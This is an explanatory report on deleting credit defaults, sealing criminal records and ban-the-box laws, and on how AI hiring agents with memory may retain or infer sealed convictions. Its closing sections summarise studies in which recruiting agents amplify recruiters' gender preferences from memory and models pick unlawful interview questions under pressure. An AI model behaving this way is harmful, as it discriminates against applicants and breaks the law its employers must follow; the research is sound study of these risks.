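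Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022), in *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, found that removing old bankruptcies substantially helped the people whose records were cleared and reduced total welfare only modestly. The overall loss seems to have been smaller than in Chile. A lender probably learns less from a ten-year-old bankruptcy than from a recent default, which would explain much of the difference, although the two studies also used different methods.

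In 2017 US credit bureaus also dropped public records other than bankruptcies from their reports. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people who lost such a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Their card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debt. As in Chile, the change hurt people with clean records who resembled those without. Among people who had never had such a record, credit moved from groups in which the records were common to groups in which they were rare.

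### Six months less in Sweden

Swedish law required credit bureaus to remove a missed payment after three years. Until October 2003, the leading bureau waited until the end of the calendar year to do so, because updating files took a lot of work. It then began removing each record exactly three years after the missed payment, which cut the average time on file from three and a half years to three. Bos and Nakamura (2014), in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, used the change to study both lenders and borrowers.

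Once people's last missed payment left the file, their number of loans and total credit limit both grew by more than half. Their credit scores were still better two years later, unlike those of the bankrupt people Musto studied. Bos and Nakamura suggest that a Swedish record is weaker evidence about a person than a bankruptcy, since it could come from a forgotten bill or a parking ticket.

Lenders became stricter after the government announced the change in March 2003. The average applicant was about as risky as before, but the people who got loans were safer. Borrowers whose defaults were deleted after three years were more likely to miss another payment one to two years later than those who had waited nearly five months longer. That difference was statistically clear only in a separate sample of pawnshop customers, who are riskier borrowers than most Swedes.

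Even so, missed payments in the whole population fell slightly after the change, and unsecured lending grew. Lending was already growing quickly, so the shorter period may have contributed little to that growth. Bos and Nakamura conclude only that they can't rule out that the shorter period was better.

### When forgetting can make a market work better

Bos and Nakamura interpret their results with a model from Elul and Gottardi's *Bankruptcy* (2015). In the model, some borrowers are safe and never default, others are risky, and lenders can't tell them apart. A risky borrower's project is worth funding if the borrower makes an effort, and loses money on average otherwise. Effort makes default less likely but can't prevent it. The register deletes each default with probability q, and a default that stays on the register permanently ends the borrower's access to credit.

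Let y be a risky borrower's income from success, r the interest on the loan, and V the future value of a clean record. Success brings y − r now and keeps the record clean. Default brings nothing now, and the record stays clean only with probability q. In simplified form, the reward for success over default is

(y − r) + (1 − q)V.

Borrowers make an effort if it raises this expected reward by more than the effort costs them. If V is 10, raising q from 0 to 0.3 cuts the second term from 10 to 7, which weakens the incentive. But forgetting may also make a clean record more valuable, because the borrower can expect to keep it longer. If V rose above about 14.3, the second term would exceed its original 10. Risky borrowers with clean records also share a pool with safe ones, which keeps r below what lenders would charge if they knew who was risky.

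These assumptions give reasons both to keep a default on record and to delete it. Bad luck causes some defaults, so a permanent record shuts out people who would have used credit well. But borrowers make an effort partly because they fear losing a clean record, and forgetting every default immediately would remove that fear. In the model, forgetting a default does the most good for borrowers late in a long clean history, who pay low interest and so have good reason to make an effort. Forgetting does the most harm early in a borrower's history, when interest is high and effort is low.

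Good records can also be kept too long. Bos and Nakamura describe a 1995 model by the economist James Vercammen in which a very good borrower's reputation is so strong that one default hardly affects it. That borrower has little reason to be careful, and dropping old repayments from the file would make recent conduct matter again.

In Elul and Gottardi's model, borrowers are safe or risky for life. If people change, there is another reason to forget. Liberman and colleagues don't estimate the effects of deletion that appear only over time, but they cite *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2018) among the work on them. A small invented example shows how such an effect can arise.

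In any year half the population is reliable and repays, and the other half doesn't. Each person has a 10% chance of switching by the next year. Lenders break even if 60% of borrowers repay. The register lists only defaults, and lenders refuse anyone with a default on file. The chance that someone who defaulted t years ago is now reliable is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^t). It is 34% after five years and never quite reaches 50%. In the long run, the market settles as follows:

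| Years until a defaulter can borrow again | Share of the population borrowing | Share of borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effective memory) | None, because lenders would lose money | 50% if they lent anyway |
| 2 | 74% | 64% |
| 5 | 52% | 77% |
| 10 | 38% | 82% |
| Never | Shrinks towards zero | 90% |

Lenders who keep no record of defaults can't cover their losses. If they keep records permanently, they lose a tenth of their borrowers each year and never take anyone back, even though almost half of those they refuse eventually become reliable. Keeping records for a short time keeps the most people in the market but leads to more defaults.

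The example works only because the register hides repayments. If lenders could see who repaid last year, they would identify returning defaulters by their lack of a recent repayment, put their chance of being reliable at 34% after five years, and refuse to lend. So a law that deletes bad records but leaves detailed good ones may give nobody a second chance. Good records also become less informative with age. Someone who was reliable t years ago is reliable today with probability 0.5 × (1 + 0.8^t), which stays above 60% for only seven years.

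### Deletion that borrowers earn

Swedish and American registers delete a record after a set time, whether or not the borrower has paid. Bos and Nakamura note that Norway and Finland remove the record as soon as the borrower repays. China normally keeps a late payment on file for five years after the borrower clears the debt, but in December 2025 its central bank announced a one-time exception.

According to the People's Bank of China's *Q&As on the Notice of the People’s Bank of China*, the late payment had to be dated between 1 January 2020 and 31 December 2025 and be no larger than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). The borrower had to repay in full by 31 March 2026. The credit system then changed the entry to "normal" and the overdue amount to zero, with no application or fee. Deputy governor Zou Lan said the limits would keep pressure on people with large or unpaid debts, as 贺觉渊 reported in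 *央行发布一次性信用修复政策* (2025).

The central bank's Beijing branch said in April 2026 that the policy had cleared more than a million records in its area, according to GMT8 Press' *In the Beijing area, over one million entities* (2026). An official in Shanghai called the results positive but gave no numbers, Yicai (第一财经) reported in *守护信用 共赢未来* (2026). Neither account shows how many people repaid because of the policy. Anyone who had repaid by the end of November 2025, weeks before the announcement, got a clean record without doing anything more. The policy could change behaviour only among people who still owed money, and they had just over three months to repay.

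Deleting defaults once they are repaid should cost other borrowers less than deleting them by date. Suppose that, of the 20 past defaulters with an average risk of 7%, the ten who have repaid their old debts have a risk of 5% and the other ten 9%. If the register hides only the defaults of those who repaid, the pooled fee is (80 × 30 + 10 × 50) / 90, or about $32. People who never defaulted then pay about $2 extra, instead of the $8 they pay under deletion by date.

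Deleting a default only after repayment has a drawback, because repayment depends on money as well as character. Someone who lost a job may want to pay but be unable to, and will keep the bad record longer than a richer person who ignored the bill for a year and then paid. A fixed deletion date eventually helps both. A register could combine the two rules by deleting a default soon after repayment, or after a longer fixed period if the borrower never repays.

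A commentary in *Economic Daily* (经济日报), *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), describes a milder kind of credit repair, which changes a record from "unrepaired" to "repaired" without deleting the underlying fact. Under the one-time policy, by contrast, borrowers' reports look as if the late payment never happened. With a "repaired" label, borrowers get credit for paying and people who never defaulted aren't grouped with those who did, but a cautious lender can still hold the default against the borrower.

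An agent has the same choice with the applicant who has the robbery conviction. A robbery can't be settled by paying, so the closest equivalent is ten years without an offence. The agent could show the conviction together with those years, or stop showing it once the applicant had earned its removal.

### What carries over to AI agents

Chilean banks lost one kind of information and had few ways to replace it. An agent that reads bank statements, job histories and old correspondence may estimate a person's risk almost as well without seeing the default. Deletion would then help that person less and harm others less, as it did for Chileans whose remaining records were so bad that a missing default made no difference. But an agent that relies on rough signs of a deleted default, such as a gap in borrowing, will also penalise people with gaps for other reasons. The credit studies can't show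 which effect would be larger.

The effect of deleting old defaults from a register depends on what records lenders keep themselves. Swedish law forbids lenders to store the credit reports they obtain, whereas the American time limits don't cover a firm's own records. A limit on the register alone gives an advantage to the lenders that keep the most information. In the first example, a lender with its own list of defaulters could offer the safe borrowers $30 while its competitors charged $38. It would win those borrowers, and its competitors would have to raise their fees.

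The incentives created by deleting credit records carry over to AI agents only if people know the agents' rules. Bos and Nakamura's results suggest that Swedes learned how long a bad record lasted mainly by having one. If an applicant doesn't know that an employer's agent drops its notes after three years, the rule can't encourage them to behave well.

The usefulness of an old record also depends on the decision. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found in *Bad credit no problem* that removing an old US bankruptcy from a credit report led to much more borrowing but had no effect on employment or earnings. Among people with similar basic characteristics, a hidden bankruptcy predicted trouble with credit but nothing about work, so an employer's agent would lose no accuracy by ignoring it.

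Bad credit can still hurt people's job prospects. In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman used the Swedish change to study people with insecure jobs and limited access to credit. They estimated that one more year of a bad record cut these people's wages by $1,000 and their credit by only a quarter as much. These Swedes had more recent records and less secure jobs than Americans ten years past a bankruptcy, which may explain why the results differ. Both the Swedish and American findings are reasons to stop an agent from using a default it saw in a loan file to make a hiring decision.

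Pooling will probably work differently in hiring. A lender that can't tell two borrowers apart can charge both an average interest rate. An employer can't easily offer lower pay to every applicant who might have a hidden conviction, so it is more likely to turn some of them away.

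## What happened when criminal records were sealed or left off application forms

American states have tried two ways to keep old criminal records from preventing people from getting jobs. Some seal the record so that it no longer appears in background checks. Others leave it open but forbid employers to ask about it on the first application form. For most people, sealing an old record did not lead to a job. Removing the question from the form may have led employers to turn away young Black men who had no record, though researchers still dispute how large that effect was.

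### How Pennsylvania seals records by computer

Before 2018, someone who wanted a conviction sealed generally had to petition a court and wait for a judge's decision. Pennsylvania became the first state to automate the process with its Clean Slate Act, signed in June 2018. *Get Ready, Get Set* (2019), a report by the Philadelphia legal aid organisation Community Legal Services, describes the law's aim as closing the large gap between the people who qualified for sealing and those who benefited from it.

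The original law covered charges that had not led to a conviction, and some minor convictions after ten years. An amendment in 2023 shortened the waiting periods and added some drug felonies. The rules are now as follows:

| Record | Wait before automatic sealing | Effect of a later conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Charge without a conviction | About 30 days | None |
| Summary offence (the least serious kind) | 5 years | None |
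| Misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of two years | 7 years | A new misdemeanour or felony restarts the clock |
| Drug felony, unless the court imposed a long prison sentence | 10 years | A new misdemeanour or felony restarts the clock |

For any conviction, the person must also have paid restitution, the money a court orders an offender to pay the victim. The seven-year and ten-year periods reward time without a conviction, which broadly fits the research on reoffending. But they start when the court case ends, so years in prison count towards them.

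Under the statute, as published by FindLaw, the matching happens monthly. The state court office sends the State Police a list of convictions that have become eligible. The State Police compare the list with their own files and have 30 days to report any record that doesn't qualify or that they can't match. The court office removes those records, and each county court issues an order sealing the rest. If the court and the State Police have different dates of birth for someone, the records may not match, and the conviction then stays public, with no step in the procedure for telling the person.

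Police, prosecutors and courts can still see a sealed record. According to Community Legal Services' *Clean Slate 3.0 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), it is also visible to employers whom federal law requires to check, to Pennsylvania's human services department for child-protection checks, and to the court that admits lawyers to practise. Expungement, which destroys the record, is much harder to get. People under 70 need a pardon to have a misdemeanour or felony conviction expunged, according to Legal Aid of Southeastern PA's *Clean Slate 3.0 expands record-sealing eligibility in Pennsylvania starting Feb. 12, 2024*.

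Since 2024, Pennsylvania has also barred employers, landlords and schools from using sealed records unless federal law requires it. Unlike the federal time limits on background reports, this ban appears to cover a copy in the memory of an employer's own agent. But an agent that stored a conviction before the state sealed it will have no record of the sealing unless someone checks its memory against current court files.

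*Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pennsylvania sealed nearly 40 million records belonging to more than 1.2 million people. A campaign official quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Clean Slate Initiative Drives National Push for Automated Record Sealing* gives a later figure of 56 million.

Fourteen states and Washington, D.C. now have such laws, according to the Clean Slate Initiative's *State Campaigns*. Missouri became the fourteenth state in July 2026. The Initiative, which campaigns for these laws, counts only those that automate sealing and cover both arrests and misdemeanours. It strongly recommends, but doesn't require, that they include at least one felony.

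Several states took years to start sealing records after passing their laws. New Jersey passed its law in 2019, and R Street Institute's *New Jersey Promised a Clean Slate Seven Years Ago* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the state could finally carry it out. Ingram's *After delays, CT clears Clean Slate criminal erasure backlog* (2026) reported that Connecticut cleared its backlog of 170,000 people in July 2026 after years of delay. New York's courts have until November 2027. They must gather each person's convictions from every court in the state and link them to any time spent in jail, on probation or on parole, according to New York State Unified Court System's *New York State's Clean Slate Act*.

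### The robbery under different state laws

Pennsylvania would not seal the applicant's robbery conviction, even after ten years without another. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Chapter 37 Robbery* makes every robbery a felony, including taking property from a person by force "however slight". The only felonies the state seals automatically are drug offences. A court can seal certain others on request after ten years, though the list in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Petition for limited access* covers offences such as theft, fraud and trespass but not robbery. Someone convicted at 18 of stealing a parked car could therefore ask a court to seal the conviction at 28, while someone convicted of pulling a bag out of a stranger's hand could not.

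The state also won't automatically seal any misdemeanour the applicant may have, because robbery is a felony and, according to FindLaw, automatic sealing excludes anyone who has ever been convicted of a felony other than an eligible drug offence. The applicant's best hope is an unconditional pardon, after which the state expunges the record automatically.

New York's law is more generous to the same person. It makes most felonies eligible for sealing eight years after sentencing or release from prison, whichever is later. It excludes sex offences and most felonies in the most serious class, but not robbery. If the applicant never went to prison, the robbery became eligible at 26, although employers may still see it until the courts finish their sealing system. If the applicant left prison at 22, it becomes eligible at 30.

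Missouri has much shorter waiting periods, at one year for a misdemeanour and three for a felony. But KRCU's *Kehoe signs 19 bills into Missouri law, including automatic expungement* (2026) reports that the state's expungement law excludes violent crimes, which would normally include robbery.

Excluding robbery from sealing is hard to justify by risk alone once someone has gone ten years without reoffending, because that time, the person's age and their number of convictions predict reoffending better than the type of offence does. Legislators may have been thinking of victims or the seriousness of the crime. Whatever their reasons, an agent can't treat an unsealed record as a sign that the person is still dangerous.

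### What sealing did for people's jobs

The most encouraging results come from Michigan, where people had to apply to have a conviction set aside. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2019) used anonymised data that included the sealed records, which researchers can rarely see. Only 6.5% of eligible people got an expungement within five years of qualifying. Within a year of expungement, recipients' wages were on average more than 22% higher than expected from their earlier wage trend. Most of the gain came from unemployed people finding jobs and people with very little work finding steadier or better-paid work.

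These people also rarely reoffended. According to Law360's *Research Boosts Push For Automatic Expungements*, 96% had no later conviction, and 99% had none for a violent crime. Prescott and Starr found that their conviction rate was lower than the general population's.

Agan and colleagues studied people whose records disappeared without their asking. They linked court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Bexar County in Texas to federal tax data, and examined three legal changes:

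| What employers could no longer see | When it disappeared | Comparison | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges without a conviction, under the federal limit on background reports | 7 years after the charge | The same people's earlier trend | None detected |
| Convictions in Maryland, under a state limit | 7 years after the case ended | The earlier trend, and states without such a limit | None detected |
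| Charges without a conviction, sealed by Pennsylvania | At least 18 months after the charge, and 5 to 6 years on average | People whose similar records stayed open because they owed court fines | None detected |

Background-check companies seem to have obeyed the federal limit. The researchers obtained records of more than 11 million charges from checks that one large company ran for 288 firms, and none of the charges without a conviction was more than seven years old.

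The Pennsylvania result is the weakest of the three, because the sealing ran from June 2019 to June 2020 and the pandemic then disrupted employment for everyone. The sample also included only people aged 18 to 25. The Maryland result is the most relevant to someone with a robbery conviction, because it covers convictions, including felonies. After seven years, employment there followed much the same path as in states where companies kept reporting the convictions.

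New Zealand automatically conceals the records of people who have gone at least seven years without a conviction since their last sentence. Dasgupta, Ghimire and Plum (2025), in *Leaving the Past Behind*, found that concealment didn't make people more likely to have a job, but it raised the monthly earnings of those in work by about 2%.

### Why petitioners gained when others did not

People who petition a court for expungement are unusual among people with records. Prescott and Starr compared petitioners' wages after expungement with their earlier wage trend, which removes fixed differences between people, such as schooling. This comparison can't fully account for when people choose to apply. Someone may apply because they have just finished a training course, stopped drinking or seen a job they want, and their wages might have risen even without the expungement.

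But the Michigan result could be entirely causal and still fit with the others. Suppose expungement raises wages by 22% for the 6.5% who seek it and would do nothing for everyone else. If the state sealed every eligible record, the average gain would be 0.065 × 22%, or about 1.4%, which a study of averages could easily miss. New Zealand's 2% is similar, but that may be a coincidence because it covers only people who already had jobs.

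Agan and colleagues explain the missing gain mainly by what happens to people before the record disappears. Six years after a first charge that led to a felony conviction, people's employment rate was 10 to 20 percentage points lower than two years before the charge. Even a misdemeanour charge without a conviction was associated with a fall of about six points. Addiction and poor mental health may account for part of this. But years of rejections also leave gaps in a person's work history, and sealing the record doesn't fill them. An employer will still see on the CV that an applicant spent the years from 18 to 25 in short spells of kitchen and temporary work.

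Platform work, such as driving for a ride-hailing app, is the main exception. These companies usually run a background check but take little interest in a driver's earlier jobs. About three in 1,000 of the people studied did platform work two years before a record dropped off their background reports, compared with about seven in 1,000 a year after. The share more than doubled, but the gain was only four people in every 1,000. Still, it suggests that a record matters most when an employer, or an agent, looks at little else.

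Many employers may also have stopped caring about a record by the time it is sealed. Agan and colleagues asked hiring professionals about an imaginary candidate whose past charge came to light just before a job offer. Half said they would not hire the candidate if it was a misdemeanour drug charge from the previous year, even without a conviction. For drug and theft charges seven years old, the share was 15% to 25% without a conviction and 15% to 35% with one.

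Both explanations are reasons to seal records sooner, but a recent record is also the most useful to an employer. In the Texas data, even a recent charge without a conviction strongly predicted further trouble, while people six years past their last charge or conviction were no more likely to offend than a random member of the population. Sealing records at seven years therefore makes employers' predictions only slightly less accurate, but by then it also does little for the person. The researchers suggest that much earlier sealing might work better, though they couldn't test sealing within the first 18 months.

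### Clearing a record without telling anyone

Some people may gain nothing because they don't know their record has been cleared. In *CT erased 170,000 criminal records. Most of those people don't know it*, Baber (2026) calls a law that clears a record without telling the person "only half done". In *Delaware accelerates criminal expungements but some don't know if records are cleared*, Hill (2026) reports the same problem in Delaware, which has expunged nearly 280,000 low-level crimes.

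Someone who doesn't know their record has been sealed may avoid applying for any job with a background check, or may disclose the conviction unnecessarily. In Pennsylvania, people can answer most employers as if a sealed offence had never happened, but if they volunteer the information, the employer can consider it.

An experiment that Agan and colleagues describe suggests that people not knowing their records had changed isn't the main explanation. After California reduced some people's old felonies to misdemeanours, researchers told a randomly chosen group of them about the change. This group did no better in the job market than the rest. But they still had a misdemeanour on file, and people might be more encouraged to hear that their record was gone completely.

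### Copies that survive the court's order

Private data firms collect court records in bulk, and a firm that doesn't update its files can keep selling the record of a conviction after a court seals it. Until September 2024, more than five years after Pennsylvania began automatic sealing, the state's sealed records also appeared on the FBI fingerprint checks that some employers use. Community Legal Services attributes this to a technical problem that the State Police have since fixed.

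A firm that kept old copies of court files could also work out whose records the state had sealed. If a conviction appears in the firm's 2018 copy but not in its 2026 copy, it was probably sealed. Comparing the two would produce a list of the people the law was meant to protect. The European rule against keeping a copy of a record after the original leaves the public register would prevent this if firms obeyed it.

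Agan and colleagues doubt that employers' own searches explain why sealing had so little effect. Only 9% of the employers in their survey who ran checks searched court records themselves, and looking up every applicant would have been impractical for large firms. That reasoning is sound for the years they studied, but an AI agent can search news archives, copied court files and its own memory for thousands of applicants with little effort. Sealing may protect people less once employers use such agents, unless the law also forbids employers to use what the agents find, as Pennsylvania's does.

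### Taking the question off the form

Ban-the-box laws stop employers from asking applicants to tick a box on the application form if they have a criminal record. Employers can still run a check, but only later, often after making a conditional offer. Supporters hope that a manager who has already met and liked an applicant will give the record less weight.

An agent that kept the result of an earlier check can undo this delay when the same person applies again. California's Fair Chance Act forbids employers to ask about or consider a conviction before making a conditional offer, so retrieving the stored record before then could put the employer in breach. A law that banned only the question would not stop the agent from using the stored record.

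In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested ban-the-box laws by sending about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers with entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws there took effect. They gave the men names more common among either Black or white Americans and assigned felony convictions at random. Employers that asked about records were 37% less likely to call back an applicant with a conviction than one without, so the question harmed applicants who had to disclose a conviction.

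Removing the criminal-record box from application forms widened the racial gap in callbacks. Among employers that had used the box, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws took effect and 43% more afterward. Agan and Starr concluded that employers were relying on an exaggerated idea of how much conviction rates differ by race. Because the researchers controlled everything on the applications, this is strong evidence about who got a callback, but it doesn't show who would have got the job.

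*The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) used a large government household survey from 2004 to 2014 to compare changes in employment in places that adopted ban-the-box laws with changes elsewhere. Among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the laws reduced the probability of having a job by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. The survey doesn't record convictions, so the study can't separate men who had a criminal record from men who didn't.

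That result has not held up well in other data. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2024) corrected errors in the dates and coverage of the laws. The estimate from the original survey stayed about the same, but a second, much larger government survey showed no clear effect. The larger survey should have been better able to detect a fall of that size, so the 5.1% figure is doubtful.

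There is also little evidence that these laws help people with records get private-sector jobs. Rose (2021), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, followed people with records after Seattle adopted its law in 2013 and found almost no change in their employment. But Craigie (2020), in *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment*, found that the laws made people with convictions about 30% more likely to work in the public sector, with no sign of greater discrimination against young minority men. Public employers may follow the spirit of such a law more closely than private ones, who can reject the person after the later check.

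Agan and colleagues also used New Jersey's law to test whether removing old records from background reports had made no difference only because employers were learning about them from application forms. After the state took the question about criminal records off the form in 2015, people whose records dropped off background reports after seven years were still no more likely to find work.

### How hiding records can hurt people without one

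Agan and Starr suspected employers of what economists call statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average of their group because individual information is missing. An employer can do this without hostility towards the group, although hostility can make the employer's estimates less accurate.

Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, and 30 people in group A and 10 in group B have a criminal record. An employer believes that 15% of people with a record will cause serious trouble at work, compared with 5% of people without one, and will accept a risk of up to 7%. If the employer can see the records, it rejects everyone who has one. Otherwise it has only the group averages to go on. The average risk for group A is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 5%, or 8%, which is above the employer's limit. For group B it is 6%, which is below the limit.

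| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 8% | 6% |
| Hired when the employer sees records | 70 | 90 |
| Hired when the employer sees only the group | 0 | 100 |

Hiding the records gets jobs for the ten people in group B who have a record. It doesn't help the 30 people in group A who have one, and it keeps 70 people who never had a record from getting jobs.

Real employers are less rigid, and they know more about applicants than which group they belong to. Ban-the-box laws also only delay the record check, so employers can still do it before hiring. But they may want to avoid interviewing people they will later reject. In this example, 30% of interviews with group A would be wasted, compared with 10% for group B, so a busy recruiter has reason to start with group B. If the groups are racial, US law forbids this even when the employer's averages are correct.

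An agent has less reason to guess when it has better information about individuals. If it can see that a Black applicant's report shows no conviction, it has no reason to assume there might be one. If another applicant was convicted of robbery, and the agent can see the date and the ten years since without another conviction, it can estimate that person's risk without relying on the group's average or the mere fact of a conviction. Anyone who hides records from an agent therefore has to make sure that it doesn't use race, or something closely related to race, instead.

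### Guessing a hidden record from a CV

A work history can reveal a sealed conviction. Agan and colleagues found that after a first charge, people moved towards temporary agencies, construction, hotels and restaurants, and away from finance and health care. An AI screener could learn such patterns from past hiring data, even if nobody told it to look for criminal records.

Suppose 10% of applicants have a record, so the odds of having one are 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60% of people with a record have a gap of at least a year early in their working lives, compared with 15% of everyone else. A gap is then four times as common among people with a record, so finding one raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. If temporary agency work is also twice as common among people with a record, finding that too raises the odds to 8 to 9, or 47%. The second step assumes that the gap and the agency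 work are independent evidence. Often they aren't, because people take temporary work because of a gap, and an agent that ignores this will be too confident.

Such guesses would hurt many people who have never committed a crime. Of the 1,000 applicants in this example, 60 have both a record and a gap, and 135 have a gap but no record. An employer that rejected everyone with a gap would turn away more than twice as many people without a record as with one. Many of the 135 would have been ill, caring for a relative or unable to find work.

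An agent can cause this harm without inferring anything about crime. Other studies that Agan and colleagues cite found that employers are less likely to call back applicants who have been unemployed for a long time or whose current job is a stopgap. If an agent learns to prefer unbroken work histories, it will mark down someone who was in prison at 19 just as it would someone who was in hospital, and it will do so even if the conviction is deleted from its memory.

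If the agent asks the applicant to explain a gap in their work history, it may force them to choose between revealing a sealed conviction and lying. An employer could avoid this for older gaps by showing the agent only the last five years of work history. For a 28-year-old applying for a warehouse job, this limit would probably remove very little information about how they work now. It would still penalise someone released from prison two years ago, because their gap would fall within the five years.

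### The fear of a lawsuit

Employers also look for old convictions because they worry about liability. Under American negligent-hiring law, a person injured by an employee can sue the employer for hiring someone it knew, or should have known, was dangerous. If an applicant with an old robbery conviction got the job and then robbed a customer, the customer's lawyer would ask what the employer had known about the first robbery. An employer that rejects someone who would have worked honestly for 20 years usually faces no lawsuit for it, so rejection looks safer.

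Pennsylvania has tried to remove this fear for sealed records. According to FindLaw's *Employer immunity from liability*, employers are immune from claims over a worker's misconduct if the misconduct relates to the part of the worker's record that the state has sealed or expunged. It was less clear whether employers were still immune if they knew about an expunged conviction. Littler's *New Pennsylvania Legislation and Philadelphia Ordinance Amendment* explains that a change in force since February 2024 helps settle this for employers whose applicants volunteer the information.

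The immunity doesn't help the applicant, because Pennsylvania won't seal the robbery. Agent memory may even add to the employer's worries, because a lawyer can obtain the agent's stored record and the log of when it retrieved it, whereas a manager who read a paper report years ago can plausibly have forgotten it. Deleting everything would be a weak defence, since the employer could have bought a new report. A dated explanation of how the employer weighed the offence, the ten clean years and the duties of the job would probably protect it better, because negligence depends on whether the employer took reasonable care.

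### Software that helps people clear their records

Most automatic sealing uses fixed rules and database matching, which don't require a language model. In 2019 San Francisco's district attorney used this kind of software, made by the non-profit Code for America, to find more than 8,000 old cannabis convictions that qualified for clearing.

Language models can do the parts of record clearing that fixed rules handle badly, such as reading scanned court files, explaining the law in plain words and drafting petitions. This would help most in places where people still have to apply, since only about one in 15 eligible people in Michigan got an expungement within five years.

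A mistake about whether a record is sealed could leave someone worse off. Eligibility for sealing in Pennsylvania depends on the grade of the offence, the sentence, any unpaid restitution and how the court grouped the charges. If an assistant wrongly told an applicant that the state had sealed a robbery conviction, the applicant might write "no convictions" on a form and lose the job for lying about an offence that the employer would have overlooked.

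Making it easier to petition for sealing is also unlikely to bring every petitioner the 22% rise in wages that Prescott and Starr found. Many of the new petitioners would never have applied on their own, and their gains would probably be closer to the small effects of automatic sealing.

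## What memory does to AI agents that screen job applicants

Sealing a record limits what an agent can find out about an applicant, but it doesn't delete what the agent already has in memory. Researchers have recently begun to measure how memory changes an agent's judgements. In most of their experiments the memory is about the recruiter or another user, so the results apply only indirectly to an agent that remembers an applicant's old robbery.

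### An agent that remembers what its recruiter liked

In *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2026) simulated an agent that helps recruiters find candidates. They took short professional biographies from a public dataset, created 10,000 job postings and divided the postings among 1,000 invented recruiters. They also gave each recruiter a history in which, for every posting, the recruiter had looked at four to ten people from the profession and shortlisted one. The choice depended partly on how well the person's biography fitted the profession and partly on gender, with the odds set by the share of men and women in that profession. A recruiter who hired nurses would therefore have a history of shortlisting mostly women.

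The agent could use this memory at three points. It rewrote the recruiter's request to reflect past choices. It then turned the request and a summary of the memory into a job description, and search software returned the 20 biographies closest to it in meaning. Finally, the model GPT-4.1 ranked those 20 people, again using the summary. The researchers switched these steps on and off to see where bias arose.

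A simple count of the men and women among the 20 would ignore their order, and recruiters look mainly at the top of a list. Gharat and colleagues therefore gave the person in place r a weight of 1/log₂(r + 1) and scaled the weights to add up to 1. First place gets about 14% of the attention and last place about 3%. The men's weights added together give the men's share:

| How the agent used its memory | Recruiters who had favoured men: after search | After re-ranking | Recruiters who had favoured women: after search | After re-ranking |
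|---|---|---|---|---|
| To re-rank only | 83% | 84% | 61% | 51% |
| To re-rank only, after a search that returned ten men and ten women | 53% | 58% | 52% | 40% |
| To search and re-rank, with gender left out of the request | 61% | 68% | 37% | 30% |
| To search and re-rank, with gender allowed in the request | 61% | 69% | 26% | 21% |
| To search and re-rank, with explicit gender words removed from biographies and memory | 55% | 56% | 39% | 40% |

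In the first row, the men's share already differed by 22 percentage points between the two kinds of recruiter before the agent used any memory, probably because they hired for different professions. The balanced search is a cleaner test because the men's share started almost equal for both. Re-ranking with memory then opened a gap of 18 points. When the agent used memory at every step and could mention gender, the gap reached 48 points.

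GPT-4.1 never re-ranked a list without the memory, so part of the 18 points could come from the model already associating some professions with men or women. Removing explicit gender words stopped re-ranking from widening the gap, but a 16-point gap from the search remained. The cleaning had left in words such as "actress" and "husband".

About 60% of the agent's rewritten requests mentioned a gender, and about 73% of the memory summaries expressed a preference for or against one. The underlying memory only listed the people each recruiter had seen and shortlisted, with an average of ten choices per recruiter. The summaries presented those choices as a general preference, much as the line "not suited to handling cash" presented a conviction as a character trait.

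Memory made the results more useful by one measure, similarity to the recruiter's earlier choices. The top five candidates had an average similarity score of 0.52 after re-ranking, compared with 0.41 without memory. But an agent that repeats a recruiter's prejudice also scores well on this measure, so a higher score isn't evidence of better hiring.

Gharat and colleagues didn't test convictions, and unlike a conviction, gender is no guide to whether someone will steal. But the way the agent read its memory wasn't specific to gender, so it might similarly pick up a recruiter's habit of rejecting people with convictions.

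### Fairness instructions and warning labels

A 2026 workshop paper, *Memories That Discriminate*, also tested a hiring agent on several workflows and found that bias entered at various steps, even though the underlying model had safety training. The paper suggests that a model's guardrails may miss bias in how the agent interprets a memory, especially when the text contains no openly stereotyped phrase. It proposes two methods for adding fairness instructions while the agent is working, one of which, Task-Aware In-Context Fairness Regulation Learning, takes the agent's task into account.

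In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) asked 18 models to choose interview questions from a bank of 200, some of which US law forbids. Over about 100,000 trials, the models mostly avoided unlawful questions under little pressure but chose many more of them when the pressure rose. Telling the models to obey the law reduced the violations but didn't eliminate them. An employer that simply tells its agent to treat old convictions fairly should likewise expect some unfair treatment to remain.

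Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, compared a fixed instruction with warning labels attached to memories. They first created a biased memory by having a simulated user ask an agent 100 exam questions. Another model rewrote up to 30% of the questions so that the user revealed a prejudice in passing, for example by complaining about an older colleague who couldn't cope with new software. The agent could still answer the rewritten questions, and it stored each exchange in full.

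After every 20 questions, the agent scored imaginary people on measures such as likely salary and creditworthiness. The people differed in a single trait, such as age, race or income. The agent could read its memory during these tests but not add to it. The researchers averaged each group's scores and calculated the standard deviation of those averages, which is zero if the agent treats the groups alike. Before any conversation, DeepSeek-V3.1's average scores out of 100 were 81 for people aged 23, 72 for people aged 35 and 60 for people aged 62, a standard deviation of about 8.5.

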